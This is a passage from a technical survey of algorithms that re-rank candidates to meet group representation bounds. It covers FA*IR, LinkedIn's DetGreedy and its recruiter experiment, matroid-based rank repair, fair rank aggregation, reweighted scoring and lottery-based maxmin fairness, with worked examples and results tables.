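
The software therefore only has to choose a type for each place, which it does by dynamic programming. It builds up the permitted mixes of types one place at a time, as in the test for whether any ranking meets the bounds, but also records the highest value a ranking with each mix can have.

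In the running example, the top three can hold two members of A and one of B. If A2 is third, the first two places hold one member of each group, and the best value is 201.1. If B1 is third, the first two places hold A1 and A2, and the value is 202.4. The software keeps only the ranking with the value 202.4, because any continuation that fits one ranking also fits the other. It discards the mix of three members of A, which exceeds the maximum.

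With q types, there are up to about nᑫ mixes, and the total time is proportional to gm + gq × nᑫ. With six types, the computation is manageable for a shortlist of ten, but a list of 100 places has 1.7 billion mixes.

### An approximation for many overlapping groups

When there are too many types for an exact method, Celis and colleagues offer a fast approximation algorithm for rules that set only maximums. If there are enough items to satisfy the condition from the previous section, the algorithm finds a ranking worth at least 1/(Δ + 2) of the best value, where Δ is the largest number of groups any item belongs to.

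The first phase sorts all item-place pairs by value, from highest to lowest. Taking the pairs in that order, it puts the item in the place if the item is unused, the place is empty and no group would exceed its maximum. The second phase fills any places left empty, from the top down, with unused items.

The factor Δ + 2 is an upper limit on how many pairs each choice can displace. Adding a new pair to the best possible ranking might require removing the item already in that place, the new item's other appearance, and one item for each of the new item's groups. Each removed pair is worth no more than the new one, because the algorithm considers pairs from most to least valuable.

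A maximum may double because of the second phase. For example, suppose a ranking has two places for news articles and allows at most one sports article and at most one business article, with no business article in first place. An article on the business of sport is by far the most valuable. The first phase puts it second, since it counts as business and cannot go first. First place then cannot go to another sports article, which would exceed the sports maximum, or to another business article, which is not allowed there.

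To fill the gap, the second phase starts a new count from zero and adds a sports article. The top two then hold two sports articles, but the rule allows only one. In general, the articles added in each phase meet the maximums on their own, so the two phases together never exceed twice the maximum. Counting both phases together would keep the ranking within the maximums, but then the condition would no longer guarantee an item for every gap.

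For items with three properties, the formula guarantees only a fifth of the best value. Real results may be much better, but no fast method can guarantee much more. Celis and colleagues prove that guaranteeing a value within a factor of roughly Δ/log Δ of the best is NP-hard.

### FA\*IR's two queues

FA\*IR deals with the simplest case, one protected group with minimums and no maximums. Zehlike and colleagues sort the protected and the other candidates into two queues by score. At each place in the ranking, the algorithm looks up the minimum in the table from its statistical test. If the list so far has too few protected candidates to meet that minimum, the algorithm adds the next protected candidate. Otherwise, it adds the higher-scoring of the two candidates at the front of the queues.

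Apart from building the table, this procedure is the greedy algorithm of Celis and colleagues applied to two groups. Given the exact minimums for B, the two queues produce the same repaired ranking. With FA\*IR's table for a target of 40%, they leave the score order unchanged because it already passes the test.

Zehlike and colleagues measure utility by the harm to individuals. A candidate's loss is the amount by which their score exceeds the lowest score ranked above them. The selection loss is the largest such loss among people left off the list, and the ordering loss is the largest among people on it. They prove that FA\*IR minimises the selection loss first and then the ordering loss, among rankings that pass the test and keep each group in score order.

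The researchers tested the algorithm on several datasets. They selected the 1,000 people with the lowest predicted risk, as if for a pardon, from about 18,000 people scored by COMPAS, a tool that US courts use to predict reoffending. They also selected 100 of the 1,000 people in the German credit data. For the SAT, a US university admissions test, they generated 1.6 million candidates from the published distribution of scores and selected 1,500.

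In the table, NDCG is the DCG divided by the highest possible DCG. The last column shows how many places the person with the largest ordering loss fell.

| Data and protected group | Share of pool | Target | Share in score order | Share with FA\*IR | NDCG | Places lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| COMPAS, African Americans | 51% | 50% | 25% | 46% | 0.986 | 319 |
| COMPAS, men | 81% | 80% | 73% | 77% | 1.000 | 161 |
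| COMPAS, women | 19% | 20% | 28% | 28% | 1.000 | 1 |
| Credit, women | 69% | 70% | 74% | 74% | 1.000 | 0 |
| Credit, under 25 | 15% | 20% | 9% | 15% | 0.998 | 7 |
| Credit, under 35 | 55% | 60% | 24% | 50% | 0.991 | 30 |
| SAT, women | 53% | 60% | 49% | 57% | 1.000 | 365 |

The share of people under 35 in the credit data rises the most, more than doubling, while NDCG falls by only 0.9%. The share of African Americans in the COMPAS data nearly doubles, and NDCG falls by 1.4%. Several groups stay below their targets because the test allows a shortfall.

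Individuals can fall many places in a ranking even when its NDCG is high. In the SAT data, NDCG rounds to 1.000, yet the person with the largest ordering loss falls 365 places. So many students have nearly the same score that moving hundreds of them barely changes NDCG. That person's ordering loss is 1.7% of the score scale, compared with 20% for the person with the largest loss in the COMPAS ranking of African Americans.

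Zehlike and colleagues compared FA\*IR with a method by Feldman and colleagues, which gives each protected candidate the score of the person at the same relative position in the other group. In the COMPAS ranking of African Americans, the person with the largest ordering loss fell 393 places under the Feldman method and 319 under FA\*IR. But the Feldman method also raised the group's share further, to 51%, which meant moving more people. The credit ranking for people under 25 is a better comparison because both methods raised the group's share to 15%. FA\*IR had the smaller ordering loss in that ranking, 0.04 compared with 0.17. In the SAT data, the ordering losses were equal, and the Feldman method caused the smaller drop, 241 places.

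Zehlike and Castillo describe a free search-engine plug-in that tests the results of an ordinary search and reorders them with the two-queue procedure only if they fail. A developer specifies the protected attribute, the minimum share, the significance level and the length of the list. The plug-in stores each table of minimums for reuse.

### LinkedIn's four algorithms

Geyik and colleagues wanted methods that could handle any number of separate groups and were easy to explain and build. They designed four, all of which use a minimum of ⌊pk⌋ for each group.

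DetGreedy is closest to the algorithms above. If a group would otherwise fall below its minimum at the next place, DetGreedy takes the next candidate from that group. If there are several such groups, it chooses the one with the highest-scoring remaining candidate. If there are none, it takes the highest-scoring remaining candidate from among the groups still below their maximums.

DetCons and DetRelaxed differ only when no group is at risk of falling below its minimum. Both then give the next place to the group whose next member is due soonest, among groups with room below their maximums. In a group with target share p, the jth member is due by place j/p. DetCons compares these values of j/p directly, while DetRelaxed first rounds them up to whole places, which creates more ties, and breaks those ties by score.

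DetConstSort can revise its earlier choices:

1. It moves down the prefix lengths until some group's minimum rises.
2. It adds that group's next candidate to the end of the list, with the current prefix length as a deadline. If several minimums rise together, the higher-scoring candidate goes first.
3. The new candidate moves up past lower-scoring candidates, but stops if the next swap would push someone beyond their own deadline.

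In the running example, DetGreedy and DetConstSort both produce the optimal list, which reaches 99.0% of the score order's DCG. DetRelaxed puts B in places 2, 5, 7 and 10 and reaches 98.5%. It promotes B1 to second place because B's first member must appear by place 3, while A's second member must appear by place 4.

DetConstSort also avoids the dead end that DetGreedy can reach with groups W, X, Y and Z, whose target shares are 40%, 40%, 10% and 10%. Suppose Y1 and Z1 have the two highest scores. They join the list only at k = 10, when their groups' minimums rise. By then the list is W1, X1, W2, X2, W3, X3. Y1 can move to first place because each of the others can drop one place and still meet its deadline. Z1 can then rise only to sixth, because X2 is now at its deadline, fifth place. The finished list is Y1, W1, X1, W2, X2, Z1, W3, X3, W4, X4, which meets every minimum.

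| Algorithm | Meets every minimum, if each group has enough candidates |
|---|---|
| DetGreedy | Proved for up to three groups, can fail with four or more |
| DetCons | Proved for up to three groups, no failures in simulations with up to ten |
| DetRelaxed | Proved for up to three groups, no failures in simulations with up to ten |
| DetConstSort | Proved for any number of groups |

The guarantee for DetConstSort covers only minimums. With three or more groups, a small group with very high scores can exceed its maximum.

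Geyik and colleagues could not prove that DetCons and DetRelaxed always work with four or more groups, but a standard argument from scheduling shows that they do. Baruah and colleagues proved that a ranking that meets the bounds exists. Suppose such a ranking gives a place to group X when group Y has room below its maximum and an earlier deadline. Swapping that member of X with Y's next member keeps both on time, because Y's member moves up and X's member moves to a place no later than Y's deadline, which comes before X's own. Repeating such swaps from the top turns the ranking into the one that DetCons or DetRelaxed produces, so both algorithms meet every bound for any number of groups.

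Geyik and colleagues simulated ranking tasks with two to ten groups. For each number of groups, they created a million tasks with random target shares and 100 candidates per group, and filled 100 places. DetGreedy had the highest NDCG but missed some minimums. DetConstSort kept slightly more utility than DetCons and DetRelaxed, but those two were slightly closer to the targets on average over all prefixes.

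All the simulated groups' scores came from the same distribution, so the results don't show how much utility the algorithms lose when one group scores systematically lower, which is when an employer is most likely to need them.

### The test on LinkedIn

LinkedIn chose DetGreedy for its recruiter search because it was simple and kept the most utility. The system re-ranked by gender, and DetGreedy is guaranteed to meet the bounds for up to three groups.

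Removing gender from the data would not have been enough. According to MIT Technology Review (2021), LinkedIn's matching algorithms already excluded name, age, gender and race, but John Jersin, a former vice president of product management at the company, said the algorithms could still detect behaviour typical of particular genders. Geyik and colleagues also preferred to re-rank finished results because the same component works with any scoring model. It can also run after other late changes, such as removing candidates who work at the recruiter's company.

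For each search, the system sets its targets from the inferred genders of the matching candidates. It then applies DetGreedy after a first model scores the candidates and again after a second model scores the best of them.

In 2018, LinkedIn ran a three-week experiment with hundreds of thousands of recruiters. A random half saw the re-ranked results, and the rest saw results ordered by score.

| Measure | Score order | DetGreedy |
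|---|---|---|
| Searches that met every minimum | 33% | 95% |
| Average MinSkew in the top 100 | −0.259 | −0.011 |
| Messages sent to candidates | baseline | within 1%, no significant difference |
| Messages candidates accepted | baseline | within 1%, no significant difference |

A MinSkew of −0.259 means the worse-off gender had about 77% of its target share, and −0.011 means it had about 99%. LinkedIn then introduced the re-ranking for all its recruiters worldwide.

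Because assignment was random, this is strong evidence that re-ranking changed the lists without reducing recruiters' use of them. The reported results do not include how many people of each gender employers hired. The fairness results also depend on the inferred genders, so the true share of searches that met every minimum could be lower than 95%. Some of the other 5% may be searches that ran out of candidates of one gender.

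### Evidence since 2019

LinkedIn's later publications put less emphasis on proportional re-ranking. Quiñonero-Candela, Jain and colleagues (2023), in *Disentangling and Operationalizing AI Fairness at LinkedIn*, divide the company's approach into equal treatment by its models and "product equity", meaning wider efforts to make outcomes fairer. For recruiter search, equal treatment means that people with the same predicted score should be equally likely to have the predicted outcome, whatever their group, and this does not require proportional representation.

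The paper classifies re-ranking as a possible product equity measure. In its example, a search returns 80 men and 20 women, and re-ranking would keep that ratio by putting 16 men and four women on each page of 20 results. Another option is to tell recruiters that women are under-represented in their search and suggest broader criteria. The paper doesn't say whether DetGreedy was still in use.

For *An External Fairness Evaluation of LinkedIn Talent Search* (2025), Behzad, Devic and colleagues collected results for 78 searches, covering about 26,000 candidates, between December 2024 and May 2025. They used Recruiter Lite, a cheaper version of the product that hides people outside the user's extended network. They inferred gender mainly from first names, and their labels matched 95% of 5,700 manual labels.

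In nearly every search for which Behzad and colleagues could see most of the candidates, women were under-represented in the first 25 places, but the gap had largely disappeared by about the hundredth place. In the 12 searches with the most complete data, average MinSkew was significantly below LinkedIn's published figure of −0.011 at 25, 50, 75 and 100 places. The researchers conclude that LinkedIn probably still re-ranks candidates by a method that takes account of gender, but that it works less well at the top.

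The shrinking gap is weak evidence of re-ranking. The researchers chose eight searches because their results were nearly complete, and six of them had pools of fewer than 200 candidates. In those six, the top 100 made up more than half of the pool, so its gender mix had to move towards the pool's mix under any algorithm.

The figure of −0.011 is also a strict benchmark for short prefixes. DetGreedy keeps a lower-scoring group at or close to its rounded-down minimum, as it does with B in the running example. If women are due 45% of the first 25 places, or 11.25 places, a list with 11 women meets the minimum but has a skew of −0.022. Behzad and colleagues subtracted the best skew achievable with whole numbers of candidates, and women still fell well below the benchmark at the very top. But DetGreedy doesn't aim for the best achievable skew. With a 30% target, for example, it may leave women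 out of the first three places, although including one would be closer to the target. Counting how often women fell below the rounded-down minimum would test more directly whether LinkedIn still applies the 2019 bounds.

In the audit, the researchers also repeated searches over five days and found that women dropped out of the top 25 and top 50 more often than men, by about seven percentage points. Bounds on a single list cannot prevent this difference.

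Extending the re-ranking to race would be harder, because DetGreedy needs a group label for every candidate. *Productionized Fairness Measurement Under Privacy Constraints* (2026) reports that LinkedIn knows the race or ethnicity of only about 6% of its US members, who gave it in a voluntary survey. The company considers this sample too small and too self-selected even for measuring fairness in general. It tried to correct for the self-selection statistically, but the corrected estimates got only the direction of the bias right and did not reliably show its size.

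## Staying close to an existing order and combining several rankings

Sometimes an employer has only an order, such as a panel's list of applicants from most to least preferred, and no scores. Without scores there is no utility to maximise, so the employer looks for the ranking that meets the bounds and changes the order as little as possible. The usual measure of change is the Kendall tau distance, which is the number of pairs of candidates that two rankings put in opposite order.

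The repaired list in the running example (A1, A2, B1, A3, B2, A4, A5, B3, A6, B4) reverses the order of six pairs. B1 now ranks ahead of A3, B2 ahead of A4 and A5, B3 ahead of A6 and A7, and B4 ahead of A7.

### Bounds on one prefix

When the bounds apply only to the top k, Chakraborty and colleagues find the closest ranking with a greedy algorithm:

1. Take the highest-ranked members of each group until every group has its minimum.
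2. Go down the original order and add anyone whose group is still below its maximum, until there are k people.
3. Put these k people first and everyone else after them, keeping the original order within each part.

If the top ten must include four members of B and six of A, the algorithm picks B1 to B4 and A1 to A6. B3 and B4 move ahead of A7, which reverses two pairs. The number of reversed pairs equals the sum of the chosen people's original places minus the sum of the numbers from 1 to k, which here is 57 − 55 = 2. This is because each chosen person passes one unchosen person for every place they move up.

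The proof that no valid ranking is closer also uses swaps. In a closest valid ranking, putting two members of the same group back in their original order doesn't change any count and never adds a reversed pair, so we can assume that every group is in its original order. If the top k still differs from the greedy choice, it includes some person b whom the algorithm left out and omits some person a whom the algorithm chose. The ranking meets every minimum without a, so the algorithm must have picked a in step 2, which means that a was originally ahead of b.

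Swapping a and b keeps the ranking within its bounds and restores the order of that pair. For any candidate c ranked between them, if the swap reverses c's order with one of the two, it restores c's order with the other. The swap therefore removes at least one reversed pair, which is impossible if the ranking was already a closest one.

### Bounds on several prefixes

Block-fairness applies the bounds at regular intervals, such as every fifth place. To satisfy it, Chakraborty and colleagues run the algorithm on each prefix in turn, from longest to shortest. In the running example, they would first choose the top ten, then the top five from those ten. Each additional requirement moves the result further from the original order.

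| Where the bounds apply | Places held by B | Reversed pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Top ten only | 4, 7, 9, 10 | 2 |
| Top five and top ten | 4, 5, 9, 10 | 4 |
| Every prefix | 3, 5, 8, 10 | 6 |

The published proof for blocks has a gap. In *Ranking and Rank Aggregation with Matroid Prefix Constraints*, Ando and Yokoi (2026) point out that a swap that keeps one prefix within its bounds may break the bounds on another. Their example has five candidates in the original order D1, D2, E1, E2, F1, and a rule that the top two may include at most one member of D and the top four at most two. The ranking D1, F1, E1, E2, D2 is valid. In the proof, F1 would be swapped with D2 to improve the top four, but this puts two members of D in the top two. Ando and Yokoi show that the algorithm is correct, using a different proof that also covers more kinds of bounds.

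### Why the greedy choice works

Their proof uses matroids, which are collections of allowed sets with two properties. Removing someone from an allowed set leaves an allowed set. If one allowed set is smaller than another, at least one member of the larger set can join the smaller one, and the resulting set is also allowed.

The second property makes greedy choices safe, because an early choice can never leave the algorithm stuck with a set that is too small. Bounds on separate groups have this property at a single prefix, if an allowed set means any set that can grow into a valid top k. The conference rules discussed earlier lack it, because they forbid any two panellists from sharing a region, a profession or an age band. Candidates 3 and 5 can sit on a panel together, but neither can join candidate 1, who shares a profession with candidate 3 and an age band with candidate 5.

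With several prefixes, each has its own matroid, and the matroids must also be compatible. Suppose the algorithm goes down the original order once and builds the best valid set for every prefix at the same time. The matroids form a chain called a flag matroid if, for every possible original order, everyone chosen for a shorter prefix is also chosen for the longer ones. The sets are then nested, and together they define a ranking.

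Ando and Yokoi prove that this ranking has the fewest reversed pairs. If the members of each set are sorted by their original places, the greedy set's best member was originally at least as high as the best member of any rival's set, its second-best at least as high as the rival's second-best, and so on. When this holds at every bounded prefix, a theorem about permutations implies that a series of swaps turns the greedy ranking into the rival, each adding exactly one reversed pair. The rival therefore has more reversed pairs.

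The rounded bounds for A and B form a linked chain even when they apply at every prefix, because there are only two groups and neither maximum rises by more than one from one place to the next. Six reversed pairs is therefore the minimum for the running example. With more groups, the bounds may not form a linked chain, as in the earlier dead-end example with groups W, X, Y and Z.

If the chain condition fails, the greedy approach may miss the best ranking. Ando and Yokoi give an example with 12 candidates and limits on the top six and the top eight. The greedy approach reverses 21 pairs whether it starts from the shorter prefix or the longer one, but another valid ranking reverses only 20. With three or more unrelated matroids, even finding a valid ranking is NP-hard.

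The theorem often does not cover rounded bounds at every prefix when there are three or more groups. Chakraborty and colleagues report that, for this case, Wei and colleagues (2022) have an exact method whose running time grows exponentially with the number of groups, and a fast one that may reverse up to twice as many pairs as necessary.

### Quotas that the matroid result adds

The matroid result also allows hierarchical quotas, which apply to broad groups and to the smaller groups inside them. An employer could require at least four women in the top ten, including at least two women under 35. Ando and Yokoi's condition for several prefixes to form a chain is that all the bounds grow in proportion to the prefix length, rounded down. Bounds of four and two in the top ten would become eight and four in the top 20. Groups that only partly overlap, such as women and people under 35, are still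 excluded.

Another new kind of quota requires that the top-ranked people can be assigned to a set of posts. Suppose the top six applicants must be able to fill two posts in each of three departments, and each applicant is qualified for only some departments. A top six is valid if there is at least one way to fill all the posts with qualified people. These sets also form a matroid, so the greedy algorithm still finds the closest ranking, using a network-flow calculation to check whether each person can be added.

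### Combining several rankings

A hiring committee may produce one ranking per member and need a single list that meets the bounds. The usual aim is to minimise the total number of reversed pairs across all the input rankings. Without bounds, this is the Kemeny rule from voting theory.

With two input rankings and no bounds, either input is a best answer under the Kemeny rule, because any output contradicts exactly one of them on each pair where they disagree.

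Bounds make even this case hard. The committee must choose a top k that meets the bounds and overrules as few as possible of the pairs on which both rankings agree. Ando and Yokoi prove that this is NP-hard, even if the only rule is a fixed number of members from each group in a single prefix. They also prove it for three input rankings. These results extend to any larger number of rankings, because adding a ranking and its reverse raises every output's total disagreement with the inputs by the same amount.

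Researchers have therefore looked for approximations. A factor of 3 means that the output's total is never more than three times that of the best valid ranking. In 2022, Wei and colleagues and Chakraborty and colleagues both proposed a simple method with this factor: find the closest valid ranking to each input, then output the one with the lowest total. The proof takes three steps:

1. Let F be the best valid ranking and N the input ranking closest to it. Repairing N gives a valid ranking that is no further from N than F is.
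2. To get from any input X to the repaired ranking, go from X to F, from F to N, and from N to the repaired ranking.
3. None of these distances is greater than the distance from X to F, so the total is at most three times that distance.

The output is always a repaired version of one member's ranking, so that member can strongly influence it. Combining the rankings first and then repairing the result avoids this, but its approximation factor is also 3, and only if the combined ranking is exactly optimal.

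Chakraborty, Das and colleagues (2025), in *Improved Rank Aggregation under Fairness Constraint*, reduced the factor to 2 + ε for bounds on one prefix, where ε is any small positive number rather than the slack in a bound. Their method sorts the candidates by their average place in the input rankings and applies the greedy algorithm for one prefix to choose the top k. It then combines the input rankings for the chosen candidates alone, ignoring groups, does the same for the remaining candidates, and joins the two lists.

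Choosing the top k by average place minimises the reversed pairs that have one candidate in the top k and one outside it, so these number no more than the best valid ranking's total number of reversed pairs. An existing algorithm keeps the reversed pairs within the top k and within the rest to at most 1 + ε times that total. The whole ranking therefore has at most 2 + ε times as many reversed pairs as the best valid one. The running time rises very steeply as ε gets smaller, and a practical version has a factor of 18/7, or about 2.57.

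The same paper gives an algorithm with an approximation factor of 2.881 for any fairness rule, including bounds on several prefixes, as long as there is a way to find the closest valid ranking to a given order. The algorithm repairs each input ranking by replacing it with the closest valid one. For every three inputs, it also builds an order that agrees with the majority on as many pairs as possible, and repairs that too. It then outputs the repaired ranking with the lowest total distance to the inputs. Ando and Yokoi's algorithm can do these repairs for any linked chain, so the factor of 2.881 applies there as well.

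Measuring change by places moved instead of pairs reversed makes the problem easier. The Spearman footrule distance adds up how many places each candidate moves, and the total is 12 in the repaired running example. This distance is always between one and two times the number of reversed pairs. A candidate put in a given place adds a fixed amount to it, wherever the others go. Chakraborty, Mazumdar and colleagues (2026), in *Fairness in Aggregation*, use this to find an exact solution for the best top k when the candidates below it need no order. They write the task as a linear program and prove that it always has an optimal solution that doesn't split any candidate between places, so there is no need for rounding, which could upset the balance between groups.

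| Where the bounds apply | Measure of change | Factor |
|---|---|---|
| One prefix | Pairs reversed | 2 + ε |
| Several linked prefixes | Pairs reversed | 2.881 |
| One prefix, all candidates ranked | Places moved | 2 |
| One prefix, only the top k ranked | Places moved | 1 (exact) |

The factors describe the worst case, and results on real data are much better. The 2026 paper combined seven users' rankings of 268 films in eight genres, with each genre's share of the films as its target. The total number of places moved was within 3% of the best possible, and 13% to 15% lower than when the researchers repaired each user's ranking and kept the best result. For 25 experts' rankings of American football players from two conferences, the total was within 1% of the best possible.

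### Rankings with ties

The methods above put every candidate in a strict order, even when the input rankings give no reason to prefer one to another. Aledo and colleagues allow ties, so the output is a series of groups of tied candidates, ordered from best to worst.

The method is an integer program, a set of linear conditions on variables that must be whole numbers. For every two items r and s, one variable records whether r is ahead of s or tied with it, and another records the same for s against r. At least one must be true, and if r is at least level with s and s is at least level with t, r must be at least level with t. The input for each pair is the share of rankings that prefer r to s. The output for the pair is 1 if r is ahead, 0.5 if they tie and 0 if s is ahead, and the program minimises the total difference between these values and the input shares.

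Rounded bounds apply to the running total after each tied group. In an example with eight items, the best ranking without bounds starts with two tied items from the same half of the pool. Requiring equal representation of the two halves rules this out and raises the total difference by 10%, from 10.78 to 11.86.

The problem is NP-hard, so large cases may take a long time, but if the solver finishes, its answer is guaranteed to be optimal. Ties also weaken the bounds, because nothing constrains the order among tied candidates. Tying all the candidates would satisfy any bounds based on the pool. A website that has to list tied candidates one below another needs a further rule for ordering them, and that rule determines the order in which readers see the groups.

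### Changing the scoring formula

All these methods move candidates after they have been ranked. An alternative is to change the scoring formula so that the highest scorers already meet the bounds. Cai (2025), in *Finding a Fair Scoring Function for Top-k Selection*, argues that changing results after scoring may apply different criteria to different groups, which could be open to legal challenge. The paper cites *Ricci v. DeStefano*, a 2009 case in which the US Supreme Court ruled against a city that had discarded the results of a promotion exam because too few minority candidates had scored high enough.

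In *Generalizing Fair Top-k Selection* (2026), Guangya Cai extends the method to several protected groups. In its example, a college gives school grades and an admissions test equal weight and admits the 500 highest scorers. They include 150 women and 30 Black applicants, but the college wants at least 200 women and 50 Black applicants. The admissions officer will accept weights between 0.45 and 0.55. The software searches this range for the weights closest to the original ones that meet both minimums, perhaps 0.54 for grades and 0.46 for the test. If there are none, it reports failure, and the officer must decide whether roughly equal weights are still justified.

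With two attributes, the order of any two applicants changes at most once as weight moves from one attribute to the other, so there are only finitely many different top 500s to check, although 10,000 applicants form about 50 million pairs. With three or more attributes, Cai shows that no algorithm is likely to be fast for every large dataset, even with one protected group. Cai uses a geometric method that tracks how the top k changes with the weights when k is small, and an integer program when k is large. On real data, these methods are up to several orders of magnitude faster than earlier ones.

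"Closest" can mean the smallest change in the weights or the smallest loss in the selected applicants' total score under the original formula. In the 2026 paper's example of the second measure, five candidates compete for two places. Under the original equal weights, the best pair scores 1.45 in total. Weights of 0.6 and 0.4 select a different pair, which scores 1.425 under the original weights, a loss of 1.7%.

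Ties are again a problem because, under the new weights in this example, two candidates tie for second place, and the choice between them could determine whether the selection meets its bounds. Cai counts a formula as fair if at least one way of breaking the ties works. With many overlapping groups, deciding whether one exists is NP-hard, even if all candidates have the same score. Like the earlier test for whether any ranking can meet the bounds, this check is fast if there are few groups and k is small.

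Unlike re-ranking, a reweighted formula treats all applicants with the same grades and test score alike. But the legal advantage is uncertain if the officer changes the weights only after seeing which groups the original formula selected, since the city in *Ricci* also acted after seeing the results. Reweighting also controls only who is in the top k, not their order, and weights that work for one year's applicants may fail for the next.

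### Representing voters instead of groups

"Proportional representation" has another meaning in research on combining rankings. In *Proportional Representation in Rank Aggregation*, Lederer (2025) wants the output to represent each input ranking according to its weight. The input rankings could come from voters or from criteria. For example, a hotel search could give 60% of the weight to price, 30% to user ratings and 10% to location.

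The Kemeny rule is unsuitable for combining rankings proportionally because it favours majorities. If two rankings are opposites and have weights of 51% and 49%, it returns the first and ignores the second. Lederer instead requires an input ranking with weight w to agree with the output on at least a share w of all pairs of candidates, rounded down. Seven candidates form 21 pairs, so a ranking with a weight of 10% must agree with the output on at least two. In one of Lederer's examples, the Kemeny rule's output is the reverse of such a ranking, so they agree on none.

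Lederer's main method fills the places from the top. For each place, every input ranking gives each remaining candidate one point for every other remaining candidate ranked below them, multiplied by that ranking's weight. The candidate with the most points takes the place. The method then reduces each ranking's weight according to how much it contributed to the winner's points, so rankings that have had less influence so far count for more in later choices. In the example with seven candidates, the output agrees with the 10% ranking on four pairs.

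This requirement does not depend on the candidates' groups, and it can conflict with prefix bounds. If every member of a hiring committee submits the score order from the running example, that ranking has all the weight, and Lederer's condition requires the output to agree with it on every pair. The output must then be the score order itself, which breaks B's minimum at six of the ten prefixes.

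## What the constraints cost individuals, and what they can correct

Repairing the score order in the running example moves four members of B up and five members of A down. A7 drops from ninth to eleventh and leaves the list, and B4 enters it in tenth place.

| Candidate | A3 | A4 | A5 | A6 | A7 | B1 | B2 | B3 | B4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score | 90 | 80 | 75 | 65 | 60 | 85 | 70 | 55 | 50 |
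| Place in the score order | 3 | 5 | 6 | 8 | 9 | 4 | 7 | 10 | 11 |
| Place after the repair | 4 | 6 | 7 | 9 | 11 | 3 | 5 | 8 | 10 |
| New place ÷ old place | 1.33 | 1.20 | 1.17 | 1.13 | 1.22 | 0.75 | 0.71 | 0.80 | 0.91 |

The repaired list keeps 99.0% of the score order's DCG, but it places B4 ahead of A7, who scored ten points more.

### Limiting how far anyone falls

In 2020, Gorantla and colleagues proposed a measure of this harm called underranking. A ranking has an underranking of γ if nobody's new place is more than γ times their old one. The repaired list has an underranking of 1.33, because A3 falls from third to fourth. The ratio gives more weight to losses near the top, where attention is greatest. But it doesn't account for where the list ends, so A3's loss of one place counts as worse than A7's exclusion.

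A limit on underranking also protects the top candidates in the original order as a group. If γ is 2, the five best candidates all stay in the top ten, and the 50 best all stay in the top 100.

Group bounds can force an individual far down a ranking. Suppose every block of ten places must hold five to seven members of A and three to five members of B, and the 100 highest scorers all belong to B. Each block has room for only five of them, so they need 20 blocks. The last of the 100 can come no earlier than place 195, almost twice their original place. This ratio approaches 2 as the run of high scorers from B gets longer.

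In general, Gorantla and colleagues prove that no method can always keep underranking below

1 ÷ min(smallest upper share, 1 − sum of the other groups' lower shares),

where "other" means every group except the one with the smallest lower share. Both terms are 0.5 in this example, which gives 2. The theorem concerns blocks, but the same counting works for prefixes. If B's target is exactly 40%, a long run of high scorers from B can force an underranking of almost 2.5.

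Their algorithm achieves the best possible factor for blocks when the limits are whole numbers and leave some room between minimum and maximum. With the limits above, it works as follows:

1. Spread out the original order. The first five people take places 1 to 5, the next five take places 11 to 15, the next five take places 21 to 25, and so on. Nobody's place more than doubles, and no block holds more than five members of any group.
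2. Fill the gaps from the top. Each empty place goes to the nearest person further down whose group is still below its minimum in that block. Once every group has its minimum, the place goes to the nearest person whose group has room below its maximum.

The second step only moves people up, so underranking stays at or below 2. If each group has at least 70 candidates, the first ten blocks all meet their limits.

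The guarantee is weaker if the limits apply to every run of consecutive places. For runs of 100 with the same shares, the algorithm guarantees B 24 places instead of 30, and the limit on underranking rises to 2.44. For runs of ten, the theorem does not guarantee B any places.

Gorantla and colleagues tested their algorithm on the German credit and COMPAS data. Underranking rose as they increased the protected group's minimum share. The algorithm gave the group about as many places as an exact method for prefix bounds, with less underranking. It gave the group more places than FA\*IR did, with similar underranking.

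The comparison with exact prefix bounds is uneven, though. For the exact method, the paper rounds every minimum up. A 55% target then reserves the first two places for the protected group, so a top scorer from outside it can rank no higher than third. Rounding down would let that person stay first. The paper's own algorithm had to meet the minimum only within blocks of 20 places, so some of its advantage comes from looser rules near the top.

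### Sharing the good places by lottery

A limit on how far people can fall from their original rank doesn't help those who were unlucky in the original order. Gorantla and colleagues describe two candidates in the same group whose estimated scores are almost equal. A fixed ranking puts the same one lower in every search, even if their scores differ only because of estimation error. Group bounds can't correct this, because swapping the two candidates doesn't change any group's count.

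Such errors can affect much of a list. For several jobs, *Humble AI in the real-world* (2025) compared rankings based on a single score with rankings that allow for uncertainty in the score. The overlap between the two, on a scale from 0 to 1, was 0.71 for a pharmaceutical warehouse job, 0.22 for a software developer and 0.002 for a sales executive.

One remedy is to draw the ranking at random from several that each meet the group bounds. García-Soriano and Bonchi (2021), in *Maxmin-Fair Ranking*, use such a lottery to spread the losses caused by the bounds among individuals. In their example, four men and four women are ordered by score as M1, M2, W1, M3, M4, W2, W3, W4. For every k from 3 up, the first k places must include at least k/2 (rounded down) members of each gender. The best fixed ranking moves M3 down one place and M4 down two.

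The bounds force the men to lose three places in total, because the earliest places they can hold are 1, 2, 5 and 7 instead of 1, 2, 4 and 5. A lottery can divide this loss equally, so that each man loses 0.75 places on average.

| Ranking | Probability |
|---|---|
| M1, M3, W1, W3, M2, W2, M4, W4 | 4/16 |
| M2, M1, W1, W2, M3, W4, M4, W3 | 8/16 |
| M2, M1, W1, W3, M4, W2, M3, W4 | 1/16 |
| M4, M1, W1, W3, M2, W2, M3, W4 | 3/16 |

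(The paper prints the last two people in the second ranking the other way round, which would raise M4's average loss to 1.25.)

The equality holds only on average. In half of the draws, someone loses three places, more than anyone loses in the fixed ranking. These losses even out over many draws, but an applicant for a single job is in only one draw. García-Soriano and Bonchi argue that the procedure is still fairer, and suggest publishing the possible rankings and holding the draw in public.

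They call a lottery over rankings maxmin-fair if no other lottery could improve one person's expected result without worsening that of someone who is no better off. Their algorithm builds the lottery from rankings that favor the people who have fared worst so far, and finds each ranking with the method of Celis, Straszak and Vishnoi. It runs in polynomial time if the groups don't overlap. Within a group, a higher scorer never has worse prospects than a lower scorer. With two groups, the lottery also minimizes the gap between the largest expected gain and the largest expected loss.

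García-Soriano and Bonchi tested this on the 1,000 highest-scoring men and 1,000 highest-scoring women in the 2009 entrance exam for the Indian Institutes of Technology (IITs). Only four women were in the top 100.

| Minimum share of women | Largest fall in the best fixed ranking | Largest expected fall in the lottery | DCG lost by using the lottery |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 44 places | 27 places | 0.3% |
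| 20% | 180 places | 96 places | 0.7% |
| 30% | 358 places | 186 places | 0.9% |

In the running example, A1 to A7 lose six places between them, so a lottery could cut the largest expected loss from two places to 0.86. But it would make the strongest candidates share the loss. If all that counts is being on the list, the maxmin-fair lottery gives each of the seven a one-in-seven chance of being left out, including A1, who has the highest score.

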